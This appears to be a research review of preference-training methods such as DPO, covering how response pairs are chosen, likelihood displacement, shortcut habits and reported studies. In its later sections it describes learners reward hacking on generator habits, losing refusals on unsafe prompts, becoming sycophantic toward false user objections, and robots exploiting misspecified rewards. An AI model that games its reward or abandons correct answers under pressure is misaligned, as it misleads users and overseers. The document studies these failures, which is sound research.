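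None of this accounts for Curci and colleagues' results. Geng and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on size-based pairs, and it gained 5.0 points on IFEval and 7.1 on school mathematics. In Curci and colleagues' study, OLMo 2 1B gained 0.2 and 1.3 on the same tests. Both learners had been through SFT but no preference training, and both studies took their prompts from OLMo 2's own preference data. The studies still differ in the size of the learner, the generators (Qwen 2.5 in one and Qwen3 in the other) and the details of training. A 1-billion-parameter learner may lack the latent ability that a contrast brings out in a larger one, but nobody has tested this with the generators and training details held fixed.

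### An experiment that would decide it

An experiment would settle whether a model can surpass the chosen responses if it varied their quality and the source of the rejected responses separately, with one learner and one set of prompts. The chosen responses would come from generators far below the learner's level, slightly below it, equal to it and far above it. Each set of chosen responses would be paired once with rejected responses from a generator weaker than the chosen one by a fixed margin, and once with rejected responses from the learner. SFT on each set of chosen responses would show what imitation alone can do. Using several generators at each level would keep one model's quirks from determining the result, and repeating the experiment at two or three values of $\beta$ would show whether a learner overshoots.

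The most important cases are those where the chosen generator is worse than the learner. If the formula is a good guide, pairing its responses with those of a weaker rejected generator will improve the learner even on the skills at which the chosen generator is worse, while pairing them with the learner's own responses as the rejected ones will make the learner worse. If Pan and colleagues' limit holds generally, the learner will end up no better than the chosen generator in either case. Among the strongest generators, a score that keeps rising as the generators improve would favour Pan and colleagues, and a score that stays level would favour Geng and colleagues.

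The scores would have to cover both answers that a program can check and open-ended requests that people judge, since each view may be right about a different kind. It would also help to set aside for testing some problems that the learner fails in all of, say, 100 attempts before training. If it solves some of these after learning to prefer responses from models that can't solve them either, it has learned something that was in neither the chosen responses nor its own earlier ones.

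## How far apart the two responses should be

Researchers disagree about how far apart in quality the two responses should be, partly because they have different goals. Statisticians who want to estimate a reward recommend pairs of similar quality, because a judge's answer provides little information when anyone could have predicted it. Geng and colleagues recommend pairs with a clear winner because they want to change a learner.

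Suppose a judge prefers note A to note B with probability $p$. For a given difference in the notes' features, the label's information about the reward is proportional to $p(1-p)$. In DPO the same label pushes the learner towards one note and away from the other. At the start of training every push has the same strength, so the average over many judges is

$$p\cdot\tfrac12\,g-(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12\,g=\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,g,\qquad g=\beta\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(B\mid x)\big)$$

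| Score difference | Probability that the better note wins | Information factor, $p(1-p)$ | Average push, $p-\tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.23 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.49 |

As the gap between the two responses' scores widens, a comparison gives less information but pushes the model harder. The push levels off, so widening the gap from 2.4 to 5 strengthens it by only 18 per cent, because at 2.4 the better response already wins nearly every time. The formula covers only the first steps of training, and a strong push can still move the model in a direction that doesn't help.

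### The gap between two generators

Geng and colleagues measured the gap in each of the 21 datasets they had made by pairing Qwen models of different sizes. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap is the larger model's average score minus the smaller one's. The learner's average benchmark score rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. Both that data and the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs have gaps above 0.55, which may be why they produced equally good learners.

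The gap of 0.55 is an average over pairs, so even a gap this small can mean that the larger model wins most of them. For instance, the gap would be 0.55 if the larger model scored one point higher in 70 per cent of pairs, one point lower in 15 per cent and the same in the rest. Once the larger model wins that often, a wider gap changes which response is preferred in only a few pairs, which may explain part of the plateau.

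Three of the datasets didn't fit the curve. Pairs that preferred Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B helped less than their gap would predict, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the 1.5B model is too far below the learner. Pairs that preferred the 72B model over the 32B and 14B models had harmed the learner. They conclude that a positive gap isn't always enough, but don't identify what else is needed. The sweep also can't fully separate the effect of the gap from that of the chosen responses' quality, since only the largest models can produce large gaps.

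### Gaps in reasoning

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish the gap in capability between the models that generate the responses from the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair. They trained Nemotron-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning, on mathematics problems with known answers.

The first experiment tested weak data directly. One dataset contained responses from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, with a correct solution chosen over an incorrect one. The other used the size rule, choosing responses from s1-7B over those from s1-3B without checking the answers. On the 2024 AIME competition, s1-7B answers 18.5 per cent of the problems correctly and the learner answers 61.0 per cent. SFT on the s1-7B responses made the learner worse and SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 responses made it better, but DPO improved it by similar amounts with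 either dataset.

Next they kept s1-3B as the source of every rejected response and used six different models for the chosen ones. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120b, rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before) and signal-to-noise (how little of the text is padding).

| Model that wrote the chosen responses | Its score on AIME 2024 | Gap in step coherence | Gap in computational precision | Gap in signal-to-noise |
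|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 18.5 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 34.8 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4B | 56.5 | 1.77 | 1.56 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B (the learner) | 61.0 | 2.01 | 1.71 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 55.0 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 60.4 | 2.08 | 1.69 | 1.34 |

Wider gaps between the generators raised the learner's scores on science questions and programming but hardly affected its mathematics, even though all the training problems were mathematical. Lee and colleagues suggest that the learner was already too good at mathematics to gain much more.

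The gap probably doesn't deserve this credit, because the rejected responses always came from the same generator. The gap widened only when the chosen responses improved, so the result also fits Pan and colleagues' view. In addition, the measured gaps stop growing near the end. Nemotron-49B's lead in step coherence is almost the same as Nemotron-8B's, but it scores 27.7 on LiveCodeBench and the 8B model scores 12.1. If the 49B model's responses taught the learner more about programming, the gap in coherence is probably not the reason.

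In another experiment, Lee and colleagues tested whether the gap is the difference between right and wrong answers. They had Nemotron-4B answer 3,500 problems and built four datasets. Before training, the learner averaged about 71.1 per cent on mathematics.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Science questions after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 57.26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09 |
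| Right | Right | 56.72 |
| Wrong | Right | 56.63 |

On mathematics, all four datasets improved the learner, even the one in which wrong answers were chosen over right ones. Results ranged from 71.9 to 73.0 per cent. The dataset with right answers chosen over wrong ones did best, and the one in which both answers were wrong did worst. Lee and colleagues infer that the learner picks up the quality of the reasoning more than the correctness of the answer. On science, the datasets with wrong rejected answers did slightly better. They take this as a hint that learning to avoid bad reasoning carries over better than learning to imitate good reasoning.

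Some of the gain may instead come from an effect of DPO that doesn't depend on the labels, or from choosing the best-performing checkpoint (a saved version of the model) near the end of training. Reversing the label on a pair exactly reverses the first DPO update, so to the extent that the right-over-wrong and wrong-over-right datasets contain the same responses, the direction of the contrast can't explain the gains from both. The differences between the four datasets are also small, at most 1.1 points on mathematics and 0.6 on science. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, however, reversing the labels did make the learner worse.

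In their last experiment, Lee and colleagues started with 16,500 pairs in which s1-32B's response was preferred to s1-3B's, and kept the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in one quality, such as step coherence. The best sets of 1,000 raised accuracy by 2 points on easier mathematics and 2.3 on harder problems. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on harder problems was within 0.65 points of the 60 per cent that the full dataset gave. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently, but its effect is hard to separate from that of overall strategy because, at 1,000 pairs, 87 per cent of the pairs with the widest gaps in step coherence were also those with the widest gaps in overall strategy.

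So two thirds of that dataset was unnecessary. It is less clear whether the selection mattered, because Lee and colleagues compare the chosen 5,000 with the full dataset and the untrained learner, but not with a random 5,000. Random pairs were hard to improve on in Oh and colleagues' experiments with online DPO.

### When similar responses push the learner the wrong way

Two responses can be close in quality and still differ in every sentence. Training with DPO on responses that are close in content can lower the DPO loss while making the chosen responses less likely on average. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be much worse.

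Write $W_z$ for the vector that the model gives to word $z$. In the one-word example, where training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely, a DPO step changes the word's score in proportion to

$$W_z\cdot\big(W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}\big)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each word's vector has two entries, one for how negative the word is and one for how common it is. "No" and "Never" are equally negative, so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes negation and leaves $(0,2)$, which points towards common words.

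| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | +2 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Never | (2, −1) | −2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Yes | (−2, 2) | +4 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

"No" was 80 times as likely as "Never" before the step and is about 4,400 times as likely after it, so the DPO loss has fallen. But "Yes" gained the most probability and is the most likely of the three words. The model now agrees more often than it refuses, even though the pair only trained it to prefer one kind of refusal to another.

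For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the internal states. Write $h_k^+$ for the state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response and $h_k^-$ for the same in the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h_k^+,\;\sum_k h_k^-\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_k h_k^+\Big\rVert^2$$

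A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. In a test of the score, the pairs in UltraFeedback were ranked by it, and models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. Edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to turn one response into the other, didn't predict the loss.

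The experiment in which preference training more than halved Llama 3 8B's refusal rate follows the same pattern. The model answered each unsafe prompt twice, and a judge model labelled refusals as better than compliance. But Llama was already fairly safe and refused both times for more than 70 per cent of prompts, so a reward model had to pick the better refusal. Picking at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices didn't cause the drop. The same training lowered Gemma 2B's refusal rate from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

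Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two compliant answers. Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and training on those raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. Adding an SFT term that raises the probability of the chosen response also prevented the drop, but it improved refusals less than filtering did.

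Later experiments suggest that a falling probability is more a warning sign than a fault in itself. The probability fell in training on Geng and colleagues' two harmful Qwen datasets, but preventing the fall usually made Won and colleagues' model worse at open-ended requests. Razin and colleagues themselves think displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction-following, where the probability may move to equally good responses. They can't generally predict where it will go, so developers have to read the trained model's responses.

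### Pairs that are hard to judge

Close pairs are also harder to judge. In *DAPPER* (2025), a study of robot skills, people saw two behaviours and said which came closer to a target. When the behaviours were most alike, participants called about 60 per cent of the pairs indistinguishable, but they were right more than 80 per cent of the time when they did answer. Once the behaviours differed enough, everyone could distinguish them and every answer was right. If people had to guess on the pairs they couldn't distinguish, and were right 80 per cent of the time on the others, only about 62 per cent of the labels on the closest pairs would be correct.

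*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that people teaching robots often struggled with the questions that algorithms chose for them, so the researchers let them skip hard ones and mixed in more random questions. AI judges have similar trouble. *SPEAR* (2026) uses a model that reads images to compare robot movements, and this judge often abstains when two movements look alike. The method therefore multiplies the expected information from a question by the predicted chance that the judge can tell the two movements apart.

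Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, checked labels from HH-RLHF, a text dataset. They trained a reward model on the data, used it to estimate the gap between the two responses in each pair, and asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83 per cent of the time in the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the narrowest.

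They then trained new reward models only on the pairs with the widest gaps and used reinforcement learning to train three learners. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the learner's response to the dataset's chosen one.

| Learner | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps | Share of pairs kept for the widest-gap result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
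| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |

The result for each kind of subset is the best from several sizes, which biases the comparison with the full data in the subsets' favour but not the comparison between the two kinds. DPO on Llama 2 7B also improved, from 66.8 per cent with all the pairs to 73.6 per cent with the 60 per cent of pairs that had the widest gaps.

Wide gaps gave better results even with a reward model, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the statisticians' advice. The filtered reward models were about as accurate as the others on test labels, but they were more confident, meaning that they scored chosen and rejected responses further apart. Reinforcement learning benefits from well-separated scores, so a reward model can train a better learner without ranking responses any better. Noisy labels also weaken the case for close comparisons. If a label agrees with another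 judge no more often than a coin flip would, it may contain almost no information, even if it is informative according to the formula.

Filtering can go too far. Lin and colleagues found that keeping 50 to 60 per cent of the data worked best overall, and suspect that stricter filtering leaves only simple preferences to learn. Moderate gaps also worked best for He and colleagues. The widest gap in a dataset may reflect a trivial failure, and few models have much left to learn from such a pair. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which the user asks the model to reply "OK". The chosen response does so and scores 10, while the rejected one offers to help and scores 2.

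A developer can ask about close pairs differently instead of discarding them. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a "distinguishability query", which shows a person two pairs at once. The person says which pair is easier to tell apart, then picks the better option in that pair only.

Such an answer says something about the size of a preference as well as its direction. If someone finds A and B easier to tell apart than C and D, and prefers A, then on the simplest reading

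$$r(A)-r(B)>\big|r(C)-r(D)\big|$$

An ordinary comparison would give only $r(A)>r(B)$. Under Bradley-Terry, a developer learns how much better A is from how often judges disagree about it, which takes many labels. Here a single person roughly reports that difference in one answer. Feng and colleagues tested the idea on simulated control and robot tasks and found it could speed up learning, particularly in the control tasks, where the strength of preferences matters most. Text could take more effort, because a judge would have to read four notes to the drummer to answer a question about two.

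### The gap relative to everything else that differs

A wide gap in quality usually comes with many other differences, and the learner can't tell which of them earned the label. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore divide the quality gap by a measure of how much the responses differ overall. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

$$\mathrm{DCRM}(y_w,y_l)=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

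where $r_\Delta$ is the gap according to a reward model, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives to the two responses. In their datasets $r_\Delta$ averages between 0.01 and 0.04, so the numerator is close to $r_\Delta/4$ and DCRM is nearly a plain ratio of gap to distance.

They trained three small models with DPO on pairs from different sources, all with prompts from UltraFeedback. The last two columns of the table show length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores.

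| Where the pairs came from | Edit distance | Reward gap | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Learner's own responses, best over worst of five | 427 and 434 | 0.028 and 0.042 | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, best over worst of five | 370 | 0.017 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B, best over worst of five | 526 | 0.021 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One response each from Gemma and Mistral, reward model decides | 542 | 0.020 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
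| The same pairs, Gemma always chosen | 542 | 0.010 | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The last two rows contain identical text. The reward model preferred Mistral's response in about 30 per cent of pairs, so always choosing the response from Gemma, the stronger generator, halved the average gap. This rule also left the learners worse than before training on six of eight measures across three chat benchmarks. A similar rule worked for Geng and colleagues, but they paired models from one family, whereas Gemma and Mistral differ consistently in style as well as quality.

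Across many such datasets, the correlation between DCRM and the improvement on AlpacaEval was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Both distances correlated negatively with the improvement, at about −0.5. Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to choose pairs from existing responses. For Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the score from 22.8 to 24.8 with the learner's own responses, and from 19.4 to 21.7 with Mistral's. For Llama 2 7B with its own responses, the score barely changed, perhaps because those responses were already very similar.

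The quality gap is still essential. Removing it from the formula and choosing pairs only for their similarity lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 22.4 to 14.8. Choosing the most similar pairs removes useful differences along with irrelevant ones.

The findings on DCRM and likelihood displacement are compatible, even though DCRM seems to recommend the kind of pair that causes displacement. This is because Razin and colleagues measured similarity in the model's internal states and found that edit distance didn't predict displacement. Two refusals may share few words and still produce nearly the same internal states, and two solutions to a sum may differ only in a digit that changes the answer. Nobody has tested whether pairs with high DCRM have low CHES scores.

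### Choosing pairs in practice

A developer training a reward model has reason to collect comparisons between responses of similar quality, provided that the responses differ in substance and the judge can tell them apart. Letting judges abstain has little downside and keeps guesses out of the data. Including some pairs in which one response is clearly better would also help to spread out the model's scores.

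For DPO, it seems safer to pick pairs with a clear winner but not to seek wider gaps beyond that. Geng and colleagues' threshold of about half a point suggests that most of the benefit comes from a small gap, though the figure is based on GPT-4o's scores and one 8-billion-parameter learner. A developer using another judge would have to find the threshold again, for example by training on a few thousand pairs at each of several gaps. Pairs of two refusals deserve particular suspicion, and a developer can screen for them with the CHES score, which takes one pass through the data.

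The evidence for wider quality gaps outside the training domain comes from one study, which also improved the chosen responses. Support for moderate gaps relies on scores that aren't comparable between teams. AI judges supplied most of the quality scores and many of the results. The most useful missing experiment would vary the quality gap and the similarity of the responses separately while keeping the chosen responses fixed, since developers who change one today nearly always change the other.

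## When the responses differ in irrelevant ways

Suppose one generator writes tactful notes to a drummer and signs most of them "warm regards", while another writes blunt notes and signs most of them "thanks". A developer correctly labels the tactful note as better in every pair. DPO will still make "warm regards" more likely, because the labels don't include the reason for each choice and DPO reinforces any feature that is more common in the chosen notes than in the rejected ones.

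Imitation copies irrelevant habits too, but at about the rate at which they occur. Comparison training depends instead on how much more often a habit occurs in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. Let the learner show a habit with probability $p_0$ before training, the chosen generator with probability $p_c$ and the rejected one with probability $p_r$. If the responses differ in nothing else, the formula for the distribution that minimizes the DPO loss gives the learner's new probability $p$:

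$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{p_c/(1-p_c)}{p_r/(1-p_r)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If a learner uses headings in 30 per cent of its notes, the generator of the chosen notes in 20 per cent and the generator of the rejected notes in 5 per cent, SFT on the chosen notes would lower the learner's rate to 20 per cent. DPO would raise it to 67 per cent with $\beta=1$ and to 91 per cent with $\beta=0.5$. The same effect can lead a learner to write good notes more often than either generator does, and it also led to the responses with 81 bold headings.

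### How well a habit predicts the label

Curci and colleagues blame such habits for the poor results they got from size-based pairs. Imagine someone who has to guess which response is the chosen one from a single feature, such as whether it has headings. He picks the response with the feature, and tosses a coin if both have it or neither does. If the two generators write independently, he is right with probability

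$$p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big[p_cp_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r)$$

Suppose a feature appears in 80 per cent of chosen responses and, independently, in 30 per cent of rejected ones. Only the chosen response has the feature in 56 per cent of pairs, and both or neither have it in 38 per cent. Someone who guesses that the response with the feature was chosen, and flips a coin when both or neither have it, is therefore right 75 per cent of the time.

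The formula also applies to features that developers want. If the larger model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and the smaller one 60 per cent, correctness predicts the label only 55 per cent of the time. A trivial habit can therefore predict the label much better than correctness does, even though the larger model is better.

More data doesn't help, because $p_c-p_r$ is a fixed property of the two generators. Random label errors average out over many pairs, but a consistent difference between the generators becomes easier to detect. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose one generator puts headings in 90 per cent of its mathematics answers and 10 per cent of its letters, and the other does the reverse. If the dataset has equal numbers of mathematics answers and letters, headings don't predict the label overall. Among the mathematics answers, they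 predict it 90 per cent of the time, and a network can learn this pattern because it can easily distinguish mathematics from letters.

Redrawing the two generators for each prompt helps, because the same model's habits then appear on both sides of the comparisons. The average of $p_c-p_r$ over all the draws replaces the fixed difference in the formula, and it is zero if the habit is unrelated to whatever decides the label. But if better models generally write longer answers, length will predict the label no matter how many models a developer mixes.

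This proves that the learner could take a shortcut whenever a fixed pair of generators has different habits, but not that it will or that doing so would cause harm.

### Single pairs and mixed pools

Curci and colleagues' experiments are relevant to both questions. The table shows how often the chosen response was longer in each dataset and how much DPO changed the learners' benchmark scores. The four other learners are Qwen2 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen1.5 4B and Mistral 7B.

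| Chosen over rejected | Chosen response longer (%) | Change for OLMo 2 1B (points) | Average change for four other learners (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, AI judge decides | 55 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

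The five single pairs changed the score of OLMo 2 1B, whose developers had collected the prompts, by an average of −0.14 points, compared with +4.80 for the original data. Length can't be the whole explanation, because both OLMo 2 pairs lowered this learner's score despite having almost no difference in length for it to exploit.

To look for other shortcuts, the researchers counted formatting marks such as bold type, bullet points and boxed answers in responses to school mathematics problems. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize chosen responses from these marks alone. For an OLMo 2 pair, when given one chosen and one rejected response at random, the classifier ranked the chosen one higher 83 per cent of the time. For a second pair, which they picked as an extreme case, it did so essentially every time. But any two models differ somewhat in formatting, so the result would be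 more informative if compared with a score for the original data.

The training records support the same conclusion. Partway through DPO, one can measure the share of pairs on which the learner has moved towards the chosen response relative to the rejected one. This share was about 27 per cent higher with single pairs than with the original data, but the benchmark scores were lower. The learner was evidently good at telling chosen from rejected responses but benefited little from it. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, assuming that the quality gap was the same in both datasets. But they had replaced all the responses, so the gap may have widened, which would also have made the pairs easier to separate.

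Their last experiment tested mixing without a judge. They sorted nine models from several families into three tiers by benchmark score, drew two models from different tiers for each prompt, and labelled the higher-tier model's response as better. Middle-tier models therefore wrote chosen responses for some prompts and rejected ones for others.

| Learner | Average single pair | Nine mixed generators | Original data with a judge |
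|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Mixing recovered between a sixth and two fifths of the lost performance for three learners and none for the fourth. Nearly all of the improvement was on IFEval. On the other six benchmarks, mixing raised the average by about 0.4 points for two learners and lowered it by 0.3 and 1.1 points for the other two. Generator habits may well explain some of the failure to follow instructions, but most of the original data's advantage must come from something else, and the judge is the obvious candidate.

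### Why single pairs have worked elsewhere

The Qwen pairs that gave Geng and colleagues a six-point gain also came from two fixed generators, so they contained shortcuts too. Containing a shortcut is therefore not enough to ruin a dataset.

Model size is a weak explanation for the difference, since Curci and colleagues tested learners of up to 8 billion parameters, and both of their 7-billion-parameter learners got worse when trained on pairs that favored Qwen3 4B over 0.6B. But most of their learners were finished chat models, while Geng and colleagues started from models that had just been through SFT. Curci and colleagues also trained on about 128,000 pairs, half as many as Geng and colleagues used with Tülu. And they sampled responses at a low temperature, which keeps a model's output close to its most typical text and probably makes its patterns more regular.

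The specific habits may matter more. In Geng and colleagues' data, the rejected responses tended to be longer, so a learner that used length as a shortcut would have learned to ramble less. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the length limit, and in their Qwen3 pairs the longer response was usually chosen. The shortcut would then have helped in the first study and hurt in the second, though no experiment has separated this effect from the other differences between the studies.

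Benchmarks can also miss the harm. Olmo 3's developers reported good results from size-based pairs, but a learner can score well on tests of mathematics and instruction-following and still pick up a fault that those tests don't measure.

### Learning to give in

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found such a fault in the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer, then objected to the right answer in one of eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

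The model gave in 12.5 per cent of the time after SFT and 31.6 per cent after DPO, and later reinforcement learning didn't undo the change. Olmo 3's preference data for this model consists of 125,000 size-based pairs, which favour Qwen3 32B's response over Qwen3 0.6B's, 125,000 pairs of responses from a pool of models, judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 longer conversations. When Blank and colleagues trained on only the judged pairs, the rate was 21.1 per cent, compared with 38.1 per cent for only the size-based pairs.

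Qwen3 32B complied only 13.6 per cent of the time, so the learner became almost three times as compliant as the model whose responses it was trained to prefer. To find out why, the researchers generated new responses to the size-based prompts and trained 15 learners on responses from different pairs of generators. The table shows some of these learners.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen generator gives in (%) | Rejected generator gives in (%) | Learner gives in (%) |
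|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama 8B over 3B | 44.9 | 26.3 | 13.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |

Llama 8B gives in more than three times as often as Qwen3 32B, yet a learner trained to prefer Llama 8B's responses over Llama 3B's hardly changed. The effect depended on the ratio of how often the two generators give in, and the logarithm of this ratio accounted for 76 per cent of the variation among the learners.

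The ratio doesn't fully explain how often the learner gives in. Qwen3 14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, but preferring its responses nearly doubled the learner's rate. All the pairs with extreme ratios include Qwen3 0.6B, so the ratio may partly be a proxy for some other difference between a capable model and a very weak one. Size isn't a full explanation either, because with OLMo 2 the learner gave in more often when the smaller model's responses were preferred.

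#### Nothing to find in the data

Blank and colleagues found no examples of giving in to the user in the preference data. Only 4 per cent of the pairs have more than one turn. Among these, the user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs, and both responses then did as the user asked. An AI judge found that chosen responses endorsed the user's view slightly less often than rejected ones did (5.9 against 6.4 per cent). When exactly one response endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one only 10.6 per cent of the time. The labels therefore mostly favour the right response in pairs that directly concern agreement with the user.

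The researchers also tried to filter the behaviour out. They compared the model's internal states before and after DPO, then removed the pairs that pushed most strongly in the direction of the change. In earlier work by others, filtering 30,000 pairs this way had reduced a different fault by 63 per cent. Here, removing up to 60,000 had little effect. The researchers also used another method to pick the 25,000 pairs that should most encourage giving in, but learners trained on these were at most 3 points worse than those trained on random pairs. The amount of data mattered much more. Learners trained on random size-based pairs gave in 14 per cent of the time with 10,000 pairs, 27 per cent with 50,000 and 33 per cent with 100,000.

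Tülu 3's rate fell from 11.4 per cent after SFT to 7.0 per cent after DPO on its official preference data, which come from a judged pool. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but used responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0 per cent, so the prompts weren't responsible for the rise.

SFT on all the chosen responses in Olmo 3's data raised the rate from 12.5 to 21.3 per cent, less than half of DPO's increase. Six other methods that train on both chosen and rejected responses raised it to between 32 and 45 per cent. Imitating the chosen responses is evidently enough to raise the rate, but contrasting them with rejected ones raises it considerably more.

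Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the training objective. When the chosen and rejected responses come from two fixed generators, the score that best explains the labels depends only on which generator a text is more typical of. A learner that raises this score becomes more like the chosen generator and less like the rejected one in general, apparently including in how it handles an objection. This explanation fits both the ratio and the failure to find individual examples responsible for the effect. It doesn't explain how thousands of ordinary answers can carry a disposition that none of them shows.

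The increase is also confined to objections that offered no alternative answer, in one kind of test, with learners of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the user's objection named a particular wrong answer, the learner gave in 97.5 per cent of the time before DPO and 96.7 per cent after. Reversing the labels almost eliminated giving in, but it also lowered the learner's accuracy on MMLU from 56 to 39 per cent, partly because a fifth of its responses no longer contained a readable answer.

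### Accurate reward models that learned the wrong thing

Robotics researchers met this problem before it arose with DPO. They call it causal confusion, meaning a model relies on something that accompanies the cause of success instead of the cause itself. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons labeled using the true reward, then trained a robot to maximize the learned reward.

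| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly (%) | Success with the learned reward (%) | Success with the true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6 | 10 | 83 |
| Feed a patient | 97.6 | 60 | 99 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8 | 1 | 97 |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training recordings, speed was slightly correlated with reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. No recording showed an arm spinning very fast. When the robot spun that fast, speed outweighed everything else in the predicted reward, despite its small weight.

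The feeding robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In almost every recording, the spoon had approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further back always brought it closer. From these recordings, the reward model learned "further back is better" instead of "closer is better". It scored moving the spoon behind the head more than twice as high as successful feeding.

Testing on held-out pairs could not reveal either mistake, because the shortcut also predicted those labels. Robots trained with reward models that were over 99 per cent accurate on test pairs sometimes still failed. To catch such mistakes, a developer has to look at what the learner does after training, or build test pairs for which the shortcut and the real goal would lead to different labels.

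Removing irrelevant measurements such as joint speeds from the reward model's input helped the reaching robot a lot. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the misleading measurement there was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger reward model worked, but adding an input that showed whether a scratch had occurred did. Tien and colleagues could make these changes because a robot's state is a short list of numbers, whereas a paragraph's confident tone isn't a separate input that can be removed.

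*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates this failure to one in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always to the right and programs learned to run right rather than to get the coin. Tien and colleagues cite a similar case in which a robot imitating an expert did worse when it had more information, because it relied on signals that merely accompanied the expert's actions.

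### What AI judges like

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are correct. When an AI judge supplies them, its biases can create a shortcut in any pool of responses, even a well-mixed one.

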